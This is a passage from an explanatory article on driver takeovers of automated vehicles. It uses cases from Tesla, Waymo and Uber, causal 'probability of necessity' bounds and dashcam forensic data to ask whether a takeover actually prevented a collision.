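# Driver takeovers of automated vehicles: how to tell whether an intervention prevented a collision

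## What a driver takeover is and why it hides failures

A driver takeover occurs when a person takes back steering, braking or acceleration from a driving system. Owners of cars with driver assistance do this, as do trained staff who ride in automated vehicles being tested. When no crash follows, the person may have prevented one, stepped in needlessly, or acted a moment before the system would have made the same correction. Companies and regulators judge driving systems largely by how rarely they crash, but the crash count is the same in all three cases.

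A takeover in June 2025, during the first days of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, shows why it can be hard to tell whether an intervention prevented a collision. A robotaxi was pulling over to drop off its passenger while a UPS truck reversed into the same spot. The Tesla employee on board, a "safety monitor", tapped a "Stop In Lane" button on the touchscreen, and the car stopped. The button takes only braking away from the system, but that is enough to make this a takeover. Futurism, describing the passenger's video, credited the monitor with avoiding a collision. Torque News noted that the car was already halfway into the parking spot and stayed there while the truck kept reversing.

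We can't tell from the video whether the car would have hit the truck, because the person monitoring the system took over before we could see what it would do next. The software might have braked half a second later, or the truck driver might have checked his mirror.

### Levels of automation and kinds of takeover

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels according to who does which part of the driving. A Level 2 system, such as the one Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and controls speed while a human driver must supervise throughout. A Level 3 system drives by itself in limited conditions but can ask the person to take over. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's driverless taxis, needs no human driver within the conditions its maker designed it for. The levels don't measure how well a system drives. Tesla explains in *Article 39*,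 its evidence for European approval of FSD, that the level reflects the manufacturer's intended division of roles, and that an advanced system stays at Level 2 if the driver has to watch the road.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a Level 2 system has no obligation to warn anyone of a problem, because the supervisor is supposed to notice it. He adds that an outside observer can hardly distinguish a Level 4 test vehicle with a safety operator at the wheel from a Level 2 car with an attentive owner. The two differ legally and commercially, but in both a person watches the automation and takes over when something looks wrong.

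Takeovers can still happen without a driver in the car. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff give guidance, which the vehicle can accept or reject, and that it has not used remote driving. Tesla's remote operators sometimes drive the car, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

Drivers sometimes take over in response to a request from the system. FSD, for example, shows a "Take Over Immediately" warning after prolonged inattention, and slows the car to a stop if the driver still doesn't respond. It is fairly clear that the car would have carried out this fallback if the driver hadn't taken over. But the warning doesn't show that a crash was coming, because the driver's inattention triggered it, not a hazard on the road.

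Other takeovers are started by the driver, as in Austin, when the system has raised no alarm and may not have detected a problem. These takeovers are the most likely to hide a failure, because the action that ended the problem may also be the only sign of it.

Control can now also pass from the driver to the car. In September 2026 Tesla began shipping a feature that switches FSD on when a frontal collision is imminent or the driver seems inattentive. According to Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion*, the feature ignores the accelerator and light braking while it acts, and the driver has to steer firmly to get control back. Pressing the brake in such a car therefore no longer proves that the driver has taken over.

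### The human as an implicit safety measure

Conventional cars have always relied on drivers to compensate for some of their faults. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists malfunctions that have occurred in production vehicles, including uncommanded acceleration, long braking lag and loss of headlights. A driver can often cope with these by braking, steering or pulling over. An engineer who rates such a fault as tolerable because drivers can cope with it has made the driver part of the safety design, even if nobody wrote this down.

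Supervised automation relies on the driver to correct driving decisions as well as to handle broken parts. For the first quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 7.44 million miles, against roughly one per 700,000 miles for the average American driver. Hetzner (2025) pointed out in *‘Elon is gambling’* that these miles "rely on drivers intervening before a collision ensues". Tesla doesn't dispute the principle. *Article 39* attributes FSD's low collision rates to several factors, including the driver's ability to take over. The crash figure measures the car and driver together, so it is a mistake to read it as a measure of the software alone.

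A small model shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the system, left alone, would crash $f$ times per million miles, the supervisor prevents a fraction $p$ of those crashes, and takeovers themselves cause $h$ crashes per million miles. The observed crash rate is then

$$c = f(1-p) + h.$$

This example uses invented numbers and sets $h$ to zero for simplicity. A system with $f = 10$ and a supervisor who catches 95% of its failures produces 0.5 crashes per million miles. A system with $f = 1$ and a supervisor who catches half also produces 0.5. We can't tell the two systems apart by their crash rates, but without a supervisor the first would crash ten times as often as the second.

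An analyst also cannot treat $p$ as a constant while the software improves. Koopman describes a hypothetical car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row. Hardly any driver will be ready to brake when it runs the thousandth. If $p$ falls as $f$ falls, a large improvement in the software may barely lower the crash rate.

Late takeovers also make crashes harder to attribute. Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active within five seconds before impact, while federal reporting rules use thirty seconds. If a driver takes over eight seconds before impact and still crashes, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD.

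### The human filter pitfall

In March 2019, Koopman named the general problem in *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, a blog post excerpted from a conference paper he wrote with Kane and Black. He argues that people filter the operating history of many systems by controlling them and by avoiding trouble in advance. The history may then cover mostly low-risk situations and under-represent failures that rarely appear while a human operator is present.

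The post is mainly about data from human-driven vehicles. Its worked example is a hypothetical automatic emergency brake that works poorly for obstacles in tight curves. Drivers usually slow down for such curves, so the brake seldom has to act there, and its field record looks clean even though it was measured and reported accurately. In an automated vehicle that takes the curve faster, the same weakness causes collisions.

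The same reasoning applies to takeovers, because the person supervising an automated car keeps some of the software's failures out of its record and also decides when to switch it on. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather or time of day, all of which may affect when drivers choose FSD. Reporting habits leave more failures out of the record. *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), another post on Koopman's blog, describes how failures with minor consequences tend to go unreported, because reporting takes effort and brings little reward. The same may be true of failures that end in a successful takeover, since they have no consequences at all.

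Crash rates from San Francisco give a rough idea of what can happen when safety operators are removed. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 15.7 crashes per million miles for automated vehicles with safety operators, almost the same as the 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Without operators, Waymo's vehicles had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while those of Cruise, a rival company, had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 in its later deployment. These figures don't measure how many crashes the operators had been preventing, because the supervised rate pools several companies and the driverless miles were not the same miles. Still, using the supervised rate to predict driverless crashes would have been about right for Waymo but would have underestimated Cruise's rate by a factor of about four.

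### Needed or not, collision or not

A takeover is needed if the vehicle would have collided had the system stayed in control. Combining whether a takeover was needed with what actually happened gives four possible cases.

| | No collision followed | Collision followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeover needed** | A monitor stops an Austin robotaxi at a railroad crossing as a train approaches (2025) | An Uber test vehicle passes control to its operator at the last second and kills a pedestrian (2018) |
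| **Takeover not needed** | A driver brakes just before the car would have braked by itself (hypothetical) | A remote operator drives a stopped Tesla into a tree stump (2026) |

A crash report is enough to tell which column a case belongs in. The row depends on what the system would have done if the driver had not taken over, which is more certain for some of the four examples than for others.

The railroad case rests on the passenger's account, reported by Hetzner, that the car "did not see" the crossing and the monitor had to stop it. The takeover was probably needed, but the passenger could not know whether the car would have braked late or cleared the tracks in time. The Uber case is easier to classify because the collision happened anyway. Joseph Avery, writing in the Arizona State Law Journal, uses it to argue that people perform poorly when a machine hands them control, because of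 complacency, inattention and fading skill.

The hypothetical driver is based on a dashcam clip that Tesla shared on October 6, 2026. FSD had started across an intersection when another car ran its stop sign, and FSD then braked hard and let that car pass, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection*. Nobody took over. If the owner had braked when the other car appeared, he could reasonably, but wrongly, have believed that he had prevented a crash. Tesla picked this clip for publicity, so it doesn't show how often the software corrects itself in time.

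The tree stump crash is the clearest of the four cases, because the car was stopped on a dead-end road in Houston and would not have hit the stump if a remote operator had not driven it. Electrek found two earlier crashes in Tesla's reports in which remote operators hit obstacles, one a metal fence at 8 mph and the other a construction barricade at 9 mph. Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators intervene, so no one outside the company can calculate a crash rate from these three cases.

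In all three, the takeover caused the crash, because the car would not have collided on its own. A needed takeover can also cause a crash, as when a driver swerves away from a truck the car would have hit and strikes a cyclist instead.

Some collisions don't fit the table well. In one crash Waymo reported to federal regulators, its vehicle was already slowing for a motorcyclist who was turning left. The test driver took over and kept slowing, and the motorcyclist clipped the rear corner. The takeover may have made no difference, yet under the strict definition it was "needed" if the vehicle would also have been hit with the system driving.

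### Three different questions

People who argue about a takeover often fail to distinguish whether it was needed, whether it was reasonable given what the driver could see, and whether it made things better. A crash in Mountain View, California, in October 2018 shows that these questions can have different answers.

A Waymo test vehicle was travelling at about 21 mph in self-driving mode when a car on its left began to move into its lane. The test driver took control and steered into the lane on the right, which a motorcycle doing about 28 mph had just entered to overtake. The two collided, injuring the rider. In its *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), Waymo said that the driver acted "out of an abundance of caution" and marked the driving mode as "Conventional".

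Waymo concluded that the takeover was unnecessary. In *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the company said its simulation showed the system slowing, shifting slightly within its lane and avoiding a collision. This is Waymo's account of its own software, and it published the conclusion without the simulation data. The takeover may still have been reasonable, because the driver saw a car coming into his lane and had very little time, although it is debatable whether he should have checked the right lane first. If the simulation is right, the takeover made the outcome worse.

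In Austin, stopping for the reversing truck was reasonable whatever the software was about to do. Whether stopping helped is less obvious, because the car was no longer moving but was still in the truck's path, and many viewers thought a human driver would have backed out.

Reasonable takeovers will often turn out to be unneeded, and good supervision makes this more likely. People need time to perceive a hazard and respond, so a driver who waits to see whether the car will brake may leave herself too little time to do it. A careful driver therefore acts early, including in cases the system would have handled. A takeover can also help without preventing a collision. A driver who brakes too late to avoid a crash but cuts the impact speed from 40 mph to 10 has made it much less severe, and a table that records only "collision" doesn't show that benefit.

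### Who needs the answer

Developers need to know whether a takeover prevented a collision so they can decide what to fix. Waymo ran a simulation after every takeover to see how its software would have responded, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). If engineers treat every takeover as a software failure, they will work on behaviour that was fine and may make the car too cautious. If they attribute a necessary takeover to a nervous driver, they will miss a chance to fix a fault before it injures someone.

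For regulators, the value of a collision-free test record depends on what they are approving. EU member states may vote on FSD, now renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, on December 15, 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). Tesla's case includes 793,000 miles of European testing by its engineering drivers, with no collisions that Tesla attributes to FSD's performance. The result would be the same whether FSD made no dangerous errors or the drivers caught them all. For a supervised product, it is reasonable to judge the combined performance of car and driver, provided customers supervise as well as Tesla's engineers do. The result is much weaker evidence that the car could drive unsupervised. Tesla's figures are also contested on other grounds. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters review in which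 researchers called Tesla's self-published numbers misleading.

To assign fault, courts need to know more than who had control at impact. In June 2026, a Tesla struck and killed a woman in her Texas home. Federal investigators preliminarily found that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (FSD) by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. Her family is suing both the driver and Tesla. Whether the override caused her death depends partly on what FSD would have done if the driver had not pressed the accelerator.

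Drivers have to decide how closely to watch the car, and they get almost no feedback on that decision. A driver who brakes and has no collision doesn't learn whether she prevented one or the car was about to stop anyway. She learns to relax over long stretches in which no takeover seems necessary. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Its driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, though Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was active.

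## What it means to say a takeover prevented a collision

Long before cars could drive themselves, traffic engineers had to work out which near misses would have been crashes. Crashes are rare, so engineers who want to judge a road quickly also count near misses, and they need a definition of one. Most accept the definition in Amundsen and Hydén's record of a 1977 workshop in Oslo. According to *New Traffic Conflict Measure Based on a Potential Outcome Model* (2019), it defines a traffic conflict as an observable situation in which road users come so close in space and time that they risk colliding "if their movements remain unchanged".

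That condition is a counterfactual, because in a near miss somebody's movement usually did change. In *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, Davis, Hourdos and Xiong turned the definition into a causal model, an early version of one they published with Chatterjee in 2011. The model starts from background conditions, such as the speeds, the gap and the driver's reaction time. Each set of conditions has a smallest evasive action that avoids a crash, such as braking at a certain rate. A crash happens when the driver does less than this minimum.

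The three researchers estimated the minimum deceleration needed for five pairs of vehicles that braked on Interstate 94 without colliding. In the tightest case, the following driver slowed at 17.3 ft/s² and needed 17.1. In the mildest, the driver slowed at 6.5 ft/s² and needed 6.2. All five events were conflicts because each following driver would have hit the vehicle ahead if they had not braked.

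"Unchanged movement" fairly describes what an ordinary car does when its driver doesn't react. An automated car keeps steering and braking by itself, so it may be in a real conflict and still need no takeover because the system is about to slow down. It may also be on a harmless path when its software is about to turn it across another lane. The 1977 definition is useful for finding dangerous moments, but to judge a takeover we have to replace "unchanged movement" with what the system would have done.

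### The but-for test

A takeover was needed if a collision would have happened without it. If it was needed and no collision followed, it prevented one. Courts often use the same test when they ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act.

The test changes only the person's action and keeps everything before it the same. It is easy to change earlier facts by mistake. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, gives the example of someone who says that if he had jumped out of the window, there would have to have been a safety net, because he isn't crazy. A careful driver might likewise say that she would have left the car alone only if the van ahead had been farther away. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us whether she needed to brake for the van where it was.

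For a large set of takeovers, the test becomes a probability. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the *probability of necessity*, or PN, as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both did occur. Let $x$ stand for a takeover and $x'$ for no takeover, and let $y$ stand for no collision and $y'$ for a collision. Then

$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y).$$

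The subscript means "if there had been no takeover". PN is the probability that a collision would have happened without the takeover, given that the takeover happened and no collision followed.

No record shows PN directly, because nobody can observe the same conflict both with and without a takeover. But Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, showed how to put limits on it:

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{P(y)-P(y_{x'})}{P(x,y)}\right\} \le PN \le \min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(y'_{x'})-P(x',y')}{P(x,y)}\right\}.$$

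The terms are shares of all the conflicts under study:

- $P(y)$ is the share that ended without a collision, whether or not anyone took over.
- $P(x,y)$ is the share in which someone took over and no collision followed.
- $P(x',y')$ is the share in which nobody took over and a collision followed.
- $P(y_{x'})$ is the share that would have ended without a collision if nobody had taken over in any of them, and $P(y'_{x'})$ is the remainder.

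An analyst can count the first three from records, but the last needs a separate source, such as a track test or a simulation of the software.

### A worked example

Suppose a company records 1,000 similar conflicts (the numbers are invented). Drivers take over in 600 of them, and 590 of those end without a collision. Nobody takes over in the other 400, and 380 of those end without a collision. A trustworthy test then shows that 90% of all 1,000 would have ended safely with no takeover. The lower limit on PN is

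$$\frac{0.97-0.90}{0.59} = 11.9\%,$$

and the upper limit is

$$\frac{0.10-0.02}{0.59} = 13.6\%.$$

So 70 to 80 of the 590 collision-free takeovers prevented a collision, and the drivers could have left the car alone in the rest.

We can check this by counting. According to the test, there would have been 100 collisions if nobody had taken over. Twenty of these happened in conflicts where nobody took over, so the other 80 must be among the 600 takeovers. Ten takeovers still ended in a collision. The records don't show whether the drivers failed to avoid those collisions or caused them, so the result is a range instead of a single figure.

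| If the system keeps control | If the person takes over | Takeovers, if none caused a collision | Takeovers, if all ten collisions were caused by them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | No collision | 520 | 510 |
| Collision | No collision | 70 | 80 |
| Collision | Collision | 10 | 0 |
| No collision | Collision | 0 | 10 |

If takeovers never cause collisions, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, PN equals the lower figure. The assumption is reasonable for gentle braking on an empty road but doubtful for swerving, as the Mountain View motorcycle crash showed.

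Drivers take over in the worse conflicts, so skipping the test and comparing the two groups as if takeovers were random underestimates the collisions that would have happened without them. In the conflicts left to the system, 5% ended in a collision. Applying that rate to the 600 takeovers gives 30 expected collisions, and limits on PN of only 3.4% and 5.1%. Without a takeover, 13.3% of those 600 conflicts, or 80, would have ended in a collision.

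Without the test, and without assuming that drivers take over at random, records alone are consistent with any PN from 0 to 100%. Tian and Pearl's result holds even when the analyst knows the exact share of every combination of takeover and collision, so collecting more records of the same kind doesn't narrow this range.

The answer also depends on the test's accuracy. If 93% of the conflicts would have ended safely without a takeover, rather than the 90% the test estimated, the limits on PN would fall to 6.8% and 8.5%. An error of three percentage points in the test would therefore exaggerate the number of prevented collisions by well over half.

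PN is easy to confuse with the share of would-be collisions that supervisors prevent. In the example, the drivers prevented 70 to 80 of the 100 collisions that would have happened without them, which is a good record, but only about one in eight of their collision-free takeovers was needed to prevent a collision.

*New Traffic Conflict Measure Based on a Potential Outcome Model* analyzes potential rear-end collisions from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded 100 American drivers in 2003 and 2004. It estimates that when an evasive action would have made the difference between a crash and no crash, drivers acted and avoided the crash at least 99.9% of the time. This doesn't mean that 99.9% of evasive actions were necessary. Of the 36 drivers who took no evasive action, 29 didn't crash either.

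Those 29 drivers are also a reason to doubt the estimate, which assumes that unavoidable crashes are at least as common as conflicts that would have ended safely whether or not the driver reacted. Only 15 conflicts ended in a crash, so at most 15 crashes were unavoidable. Unless reacting would have made many of the 29 crash, the assumption is wrong for these data.

### What a claim has to specify

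Adding a detail to the "if" part of a counterfactual can turn it from true to false. Collins points out that a match may be such that it would light if struck, but not if struck in the absence of oxygen. Claims about takeovers have the same weakness, and someone who makes one has to fix four things before it can be true or false:

- what replaces the takeover: the system alone, the system plus automatic emergency braking, or a later takeover;
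- which version of the driving software is in control;
- how other road users respond;
- how long after the takeover the claim runs.

The first choice alone can reverse the conclusion. Imagine a car travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) towards a parked van that its driving software has failed to detect. The driver brakes 40 metres from the van and stops in time. With the software alone in control, the car would have hit the van, so the takeover prevented a collision.

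Suppose the car also has separate emergency braking, which acts 1.5 seconds before contact and slows the car at 8 m/s². It would have started braking 22.5 metres from the van and needed 14 metres to stop. The takeover was therefore not needed, although the driver, the van and the software's mistake are the same as before.

Compared with a later takeover, this one did not prevent a collision. A driver who waited another second and then braked at 6 m/s² would still have stopped about 6 metres short. If the car had no emergency braking, somebody had to take over, but they could have done so a second later.

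The right alternative to compare a takeover with depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for faults in the driving software should compare the takeover with the software alone, because emergency braking would hide the software's failure to detect the van. Someone judging whether the customer was in danger should compare it with what the car would have done with every system that was switched on that day. A trainer can compare it with a later takeover to learn whether the driver acted too early.

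One objection to calling the takeover unneeded when emergency braking was ready is that the driver stopped the car and the emergency brake did nothing. Philosophers call such cases preemption. In Collins's version, Billy stands ready to throw a rock at a bottle if Suzy doesn't. Suzy throws hers and breaks the bottle, which would have broken even without her.

In *Causation as Influence* (2004), the philosopher David Lewis argues that we should consider when and how an effect would have occurred, as well as whether it would have. By that standard the driver mattered, because braking earlier changed where and how sharply the car stopped. This is a good reason to credit her with stopping the car, but the takeover wasn't needed to prevent a collision, because the car would have avoided the van without it.

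The mathematics also has to fit the choice of alternative. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) points out that the standard definitions can't answer questions involving more than two options. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives limits for the general case.

Suppose none of the 1,000 conflicts in the example involved emergency braking, and a test shows that 96% would have ended safely with the system plus emergency braking. If a driver took over and avoided a collision, the chance that the system plus emergency braking would have failed to prevent one is between 0 and 6.8%. It could be zero because the 40 conflicts that would still have ended in a collision could all be ones where nobody took over or the takeover failed.

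*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) examines how knowing more about causes can narrow such a range. Here we need only assume that emergency braking never causes a collision. Then at most 20 of the 40 can be in conflicts where nobody took over, and at most ten more can be in takeovers that ended in a collision. At least ten must therefore be among the 590 collision-free takeovers, which raises the lower limit to 1.7%.

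#### The four choices in Uber's test cars

The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was a Volvo with its own emergency braking. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Vehicle Automation Report*, Volvo's system was active when a person drove but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. One reason was that the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. The NTSB told the Senate that switching it off had removed a layer of safety redundancy.

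For that car, "the system plus emergency braking" was never a real alternative. A takeover would also have both put a person in control and made Volvo's emergency braking available again. The report doesn't establish whether that braking would have avoided the crash.

The software version also mattered. The version in the car detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software and told investigators that this version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. From about 45 mph, the car could then have stopped before the point of impact by slowing at roughly 2.6 m/s², and Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s².

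If the operator had braked to a stop three seconds before impact, she would have prevented a collision that the March software was going to cause. The September software would probably have made the same takeover unnecessary. Replaying an old takeover on new software is therefore a useful way to check whether the fault still exists, but it doesn't show whether the takeover was needed at the time.

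A claim that a takeover prevented a collision has to account for how other people would have responded, as an earlier Uber crash shows. An oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. There would have been no collision without the takeover if the oncoming driver was about to swerve back, but otherwise the takeover may have replaced a head-on crash with a much milder one. Examining the test car's software isn't enough to tell which is true, because the answer also depends on what the other driver would have done.

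Even a one-second difference in the time horizon can matter. When Uber's 2018 software detected an emergency, it delayed its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It then braked if the hazard remained and braking within its limits could still avoid the collision. Someone who looked at only the first half second after a takeover would wrongly conclude that the car was never going to brake.

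The horizon can also be too long. A car that stops safely for an obstacle might be hit from behind twenty seconds later, and by then the result depends on drivers who were nowhere near the takeover. Lewis similarly says that historical counterfactuals over long intervals become too speculative for anyone to know much about them. The horizon can sensibly end once the original conflict is over and the vehicles are clear of each other or at rest.

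### Does a single takeover have a definite answer?

In Tian and Pearl's framework, once a claim specifies all four things, any particular takeover either prevented a collision or did not. If we knew every relevant background condition, the outcome would follow from whether the person took over, and each takeover would belong to exactly one row of the table above. The range of 11.9% to 13.6% is due only to our not knowing which row.

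There may be no definite answer to whether a car would have collided without the takeover, because tiny differences in computer timing or in another driver's attention could decide whether two vehicles touch. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which Collins uses, "the car would have collided" is true only if, among the possible courses of events without the takeover, one with a collision is more similar to what really happened than any without a collision. If the two kinds are equally similar, it is false that the car would have collided and also false that it would have escaped, and we can give only a probability of collision.

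I don't think this uncertainty matters for most takeovers. A car heading for a wall at 30 mph from five metres away will hit it, whatever its software does. The uncertainty matters in close cases, where a few centimetres or a tenth of a second decides the outcome. In those cases, we may only be able to give a probability, even with perfect records.

More often we have only a probability because we know too little about the event. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki and Cai, 2012) shows that measuring the circumstances of an event can narrow the limits on the probability of necessity (PN). Such measurements can also change the probability we assign to an individual takeover.

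Suppose that in 100 of the 600 takeovers the driver acted with very little room left. Of these close takeovers, 92 ended without a collision, as did 498 of the other 500. Separate tests show that 70 of the 100 close takeovers would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over, compared with 10 of the other 500. PN is then between 67% and 76% for the close takeovers and about 2% for the others. The figure of 12% or 13% was correct for a takeover we knew nothing else about, but it is much too low for the close takeovers and too high for the others.

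A court deciding one case can ask whether the takeover more probably than not prevented a collision. Each of the 92 close takeovers meets that standard when the extra information is used, but none of the 590 takeovers meets it otherwise.

This makes the court's rule a poor way to count prevented collisions. Applying it to each takeover in the original example gives a total of zero, even though we know that at least 70 of them prevented a collision. Adding up the probabilities avoids this mistake.

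Davis and colleagues calculated the chance of a crash in each of the five near misses on Interstate 94 if the following driver had braked like people in surprise-braking tests. It was 13.8% for the tightest case, 0.4% for the next and about zero for the other three, which adds up to 0.142 expected crashes. If they had assumed no braking at all, the total would have been five.

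## What video, steering and pedal records show

To tell whether a driver took over with almost no room left or with room to spare, an investigator needs to know how fast the vehicles were moving, how far apart they were, and the order of events. This usually takes several records, because a forward camera shows the vehicle ahead and a brake signal shows the driver's braking, but neither shows both.

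### Measuring speed and distance from video

Forward video shows what was on the road and when it came into view. It can also show whether another driver had begun to brake or swerve before the takeover. It doesn't show whether the automated car's driver or its software slowed the car, since both look the same through the windscreen.

Analysts can also use photogrammetry to measure speeds from video. In a method called reverse projection, they work out the camera's focal length and lens distortion. They then adjust the position of the camera, or of a three-dimensional model of another vehicle, until the model lines up with the picture. They calculate speed from the distance between two positions and the time between the frames.

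Molnar and Peck (2023), in *Evaluation of Tesla Dashcam Video System for Speed Determination*, calculated speeds from video recorded by the built-in cameras of a 2019 Tesla Model 3. They measured the Tesla's own speed while it cruised and accelerated. They then parked it and measured the speeds of one vehicle approaching from behind and another from the front, offset to one side. The mean difference from GPS was between 0.38 and 0.72 mph across the tests. Jorgensen, Swinford and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Several Tesla Dashcam Angles for Model 3 and Y*, added the side cameras and moving Teslas, and their results were within 2 km/h of GPS.

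Errors this small hardly matter when two vehicles are closing fast, but they can matter when the closing speed is low. If a car is 20 metres from a truck and closing at 10 m/s, its time-to-collision (TTC), the gap divided by the closing speed, is 2 seconds. An error of 0.72 mph in the closing speed changes that by less than a tenth of a second. At 4 metres and 2 m/s, the TTC is also 2 seconds, but the same error could put it anywhere from 1.7 to 2.4 seconds.

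Video can give an accurate speed for the other vehicle even when its estimated distance is wrong. If the analyst places the vehicle half a metre too far away in every frame, the error cancels out when the analyst calculates speed, but the measured gap is still half a metre too large. That can be the difference between a collision and a near miss, so in a close case the analyst should check the gap separately, for example against lane markings measured at the scene.

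### Whether a hand or a motor turned the wheel

In most cars the steering motor is mechanically connected to the steering wheel, so the wheel turns when the software steers. A record of the wheel's angle therefore shows which way the car was steering, but not whether the driver or the motor turned the wheel.

Power steering systems measure how hard the driver is turning the wheel, usually from the twist in a slender bar between the wheel and the steering gear. The bar hardly twists when the motor turns the wheel and nobody is holding it, but it twists a lot when the driver pulls against the motor.

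Suppose a log shows the wheel turning 8 degrees to the left in half a second, with the automation switching off partway through. The driver may have seen a hazard and pulled left until the automation switched off, or the system may have begun to swerve and the driver grabbed the wheel to stop it. The steering angle could look the same in both cases until the automation switched off, but the torque would differ. In the first case, the torque sensor would show a pull to the left from the start. In the second, it would show almost nothing, then a pull to the right.

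Driver-assistance systems stop steering when the driver applies more than a threshold torque to the wheel. Below that threshold, the system keeps steering, and both the driver and the motor may contribute to the steering angle. A torque above the threshold just before the system switched off is good evidence that the driver ended the automated steering. Manufacturers choose their own thresholds, so the analyst has to know the one for that particular car and software.

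The steering wheel can also register torque when the driver is not trying to steer. A hand resting on one side of the wheel produces torque, and so does the wheel's own inertia when the motor moves it quickly. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, therefore count steering as the driver's action only if the car detects the driver's effort and the wheel is also turning faster than 2 degrees per second. This rule excludes most resting hands, but it records slow, gentle corrections as starting a little later than they did.

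### What a pedal signal can establish

A brake signal is often just on or off. *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule on crash recorders from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports SAE's objection that "on" may mean only that a driver tapped the pedal to cancel cruise control or rested a foot on it. NHTSA replied that it was studying whether drivers acted at all, so any use of the pedal counted.

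SAE's objection matters more for a takeover, because tapping the brake is a normal way to switch the assistance off. The brake record may show the same "on" for a driver who wants to leave the motorway and one who sees a stopped van. The car's deceleration afterwards helps to distinguish them, since a tap barely slows the car and an emergency stop slows it sharply.

In the data that Tesla streams from its cars to outside developers, "brake pedal position" is the pressure in the master cylinder, which pushes fluid to the brakes. In a car whose electric booster can press on that cylinder by itself, the pressure may rise without a foot on the pedal.

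An accelerator record is most useful when it gives the pedal's position. NHTSA points out that pedal and throttle don't always correspond in modern cars, and during automated driving the software can apply power when nobody is touching the pedal. Pressing the accelerator switches some systems off but overrides others only while the pedal is pressed, so Wang and Zhou leave accelerator presses out when they time takeovers. A driver who cancels automation with a button or stalk may leave no trace in the pedal or steering records.

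### The data in Tesla's dashcam files

Tesla owners can now get some of these signals without asking the company. Tesla says clips contain them if the car has a third-generation or newer Tesla computer running firmware 2025.44.25 or later, though a parked car may not record any. According to *Tesla*, a heise online news report on the update, the car writes the readings into the video stream, synchronised with the frames. Ordinary video players don't display them, but Tesla publishes a free viewer and the schema for decoding them.

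A forensic consultancy took one 60-second clip apart byte by byte in Harper Shaw Investigation Consultants' *Tesla SEI Forensics* (2026), with help from an AI assistant. The clip had 2,174 frames, about 36 per second, each with its own set of readings. The file that Tesla's viewer exported from it has sixteen columns:

- speed, gear and accelerator position;
- steering-wheel angle;
- whether the brake was applied (true or false);
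- left and right indicators;
- the automation state;
- latitude, longitude and heading;
- acceleration along three axes;
- a version number and a frame counter.

The data columns available to an owner don't include driver torque, brake pressure, takeover warnings, the positions of other vehicles or the path that the software planned. The automation state is recorded as off, cruise control, Autosteer or FSD. If the wheel turns sharply while the state is still FSD, an owner can't tell from these data whether the driver or the car turned it.

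The consultancy found a speed of 12.511 m/s in the raw bytes of the first frame, the same as in Tesla's export. This shows that the viewer decodes the file correctly, but confirming the car's actual speed would take an independent measurement such as photogrammetry. Units also need checking. Heise online gives the accelerator's scale as 0 to 1, but the first frame has a value of 15.6, which the consultancy reads as a percentage.

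The driver never braked in the test clip and the automation was off throughout, so the clip also doesn't show whether the "Brake applied" column turns true only when a foot is on the pedal or also when FSD brakes by itself. Decoding a clip in which FSD stops for a red light unaided could settle this. Until then, the column is weak evidence that a driver braked while FSD was on.

To save space, the file format leaves out any value that is "false" or "none", and the viewer fills it in. *Tesla Dashcam SEI Decoder*, by the consultancy's investigator, Lowdon, treats a missing brake value as proof that the brake was off. It isn't proof, because the value would also be missing if a fault had stopped the car from writing it.

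Someone could alter existing readings without re-encoding the video, because they are stored separately from the picture. The consultancy also argues that adding such data afterwards would require re-encoding the whole video, which would change the file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. A changed hash would reveal tampering only if someone had recorded the original, so it is safer to copy the file and record its hash soon after the event. Jorgensen and colleagues describe ways to judge how likely copies that turn up later are to be genuine.

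### Who acted first

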